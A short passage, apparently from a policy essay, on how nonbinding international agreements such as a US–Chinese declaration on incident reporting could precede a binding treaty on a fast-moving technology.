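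Some governments may prefer not to make binding promises. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2022) assembles more than 3,000 nonbinding US agreements and finds that they increasingly overshadow treaties. US officials can conclude them without Senate approval, which suits a fast-moving technology. But the US government has not traditionally collected them centrally or reported them systematically to Congress, and recent legislation has only partly changed this. A new government can drop such a promise without giving notice, and the public may not find out.

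Nonbinding agreements can prepare the way for a treaty. Scher and colleagues sketch a sequence that begins with a joint US–Chinese declaration and information exchanges, and adds binding limits later. A declaration on incident reporting, for example, could give both governments practice at sharing evidence before they have to rely on each other's inspectors.
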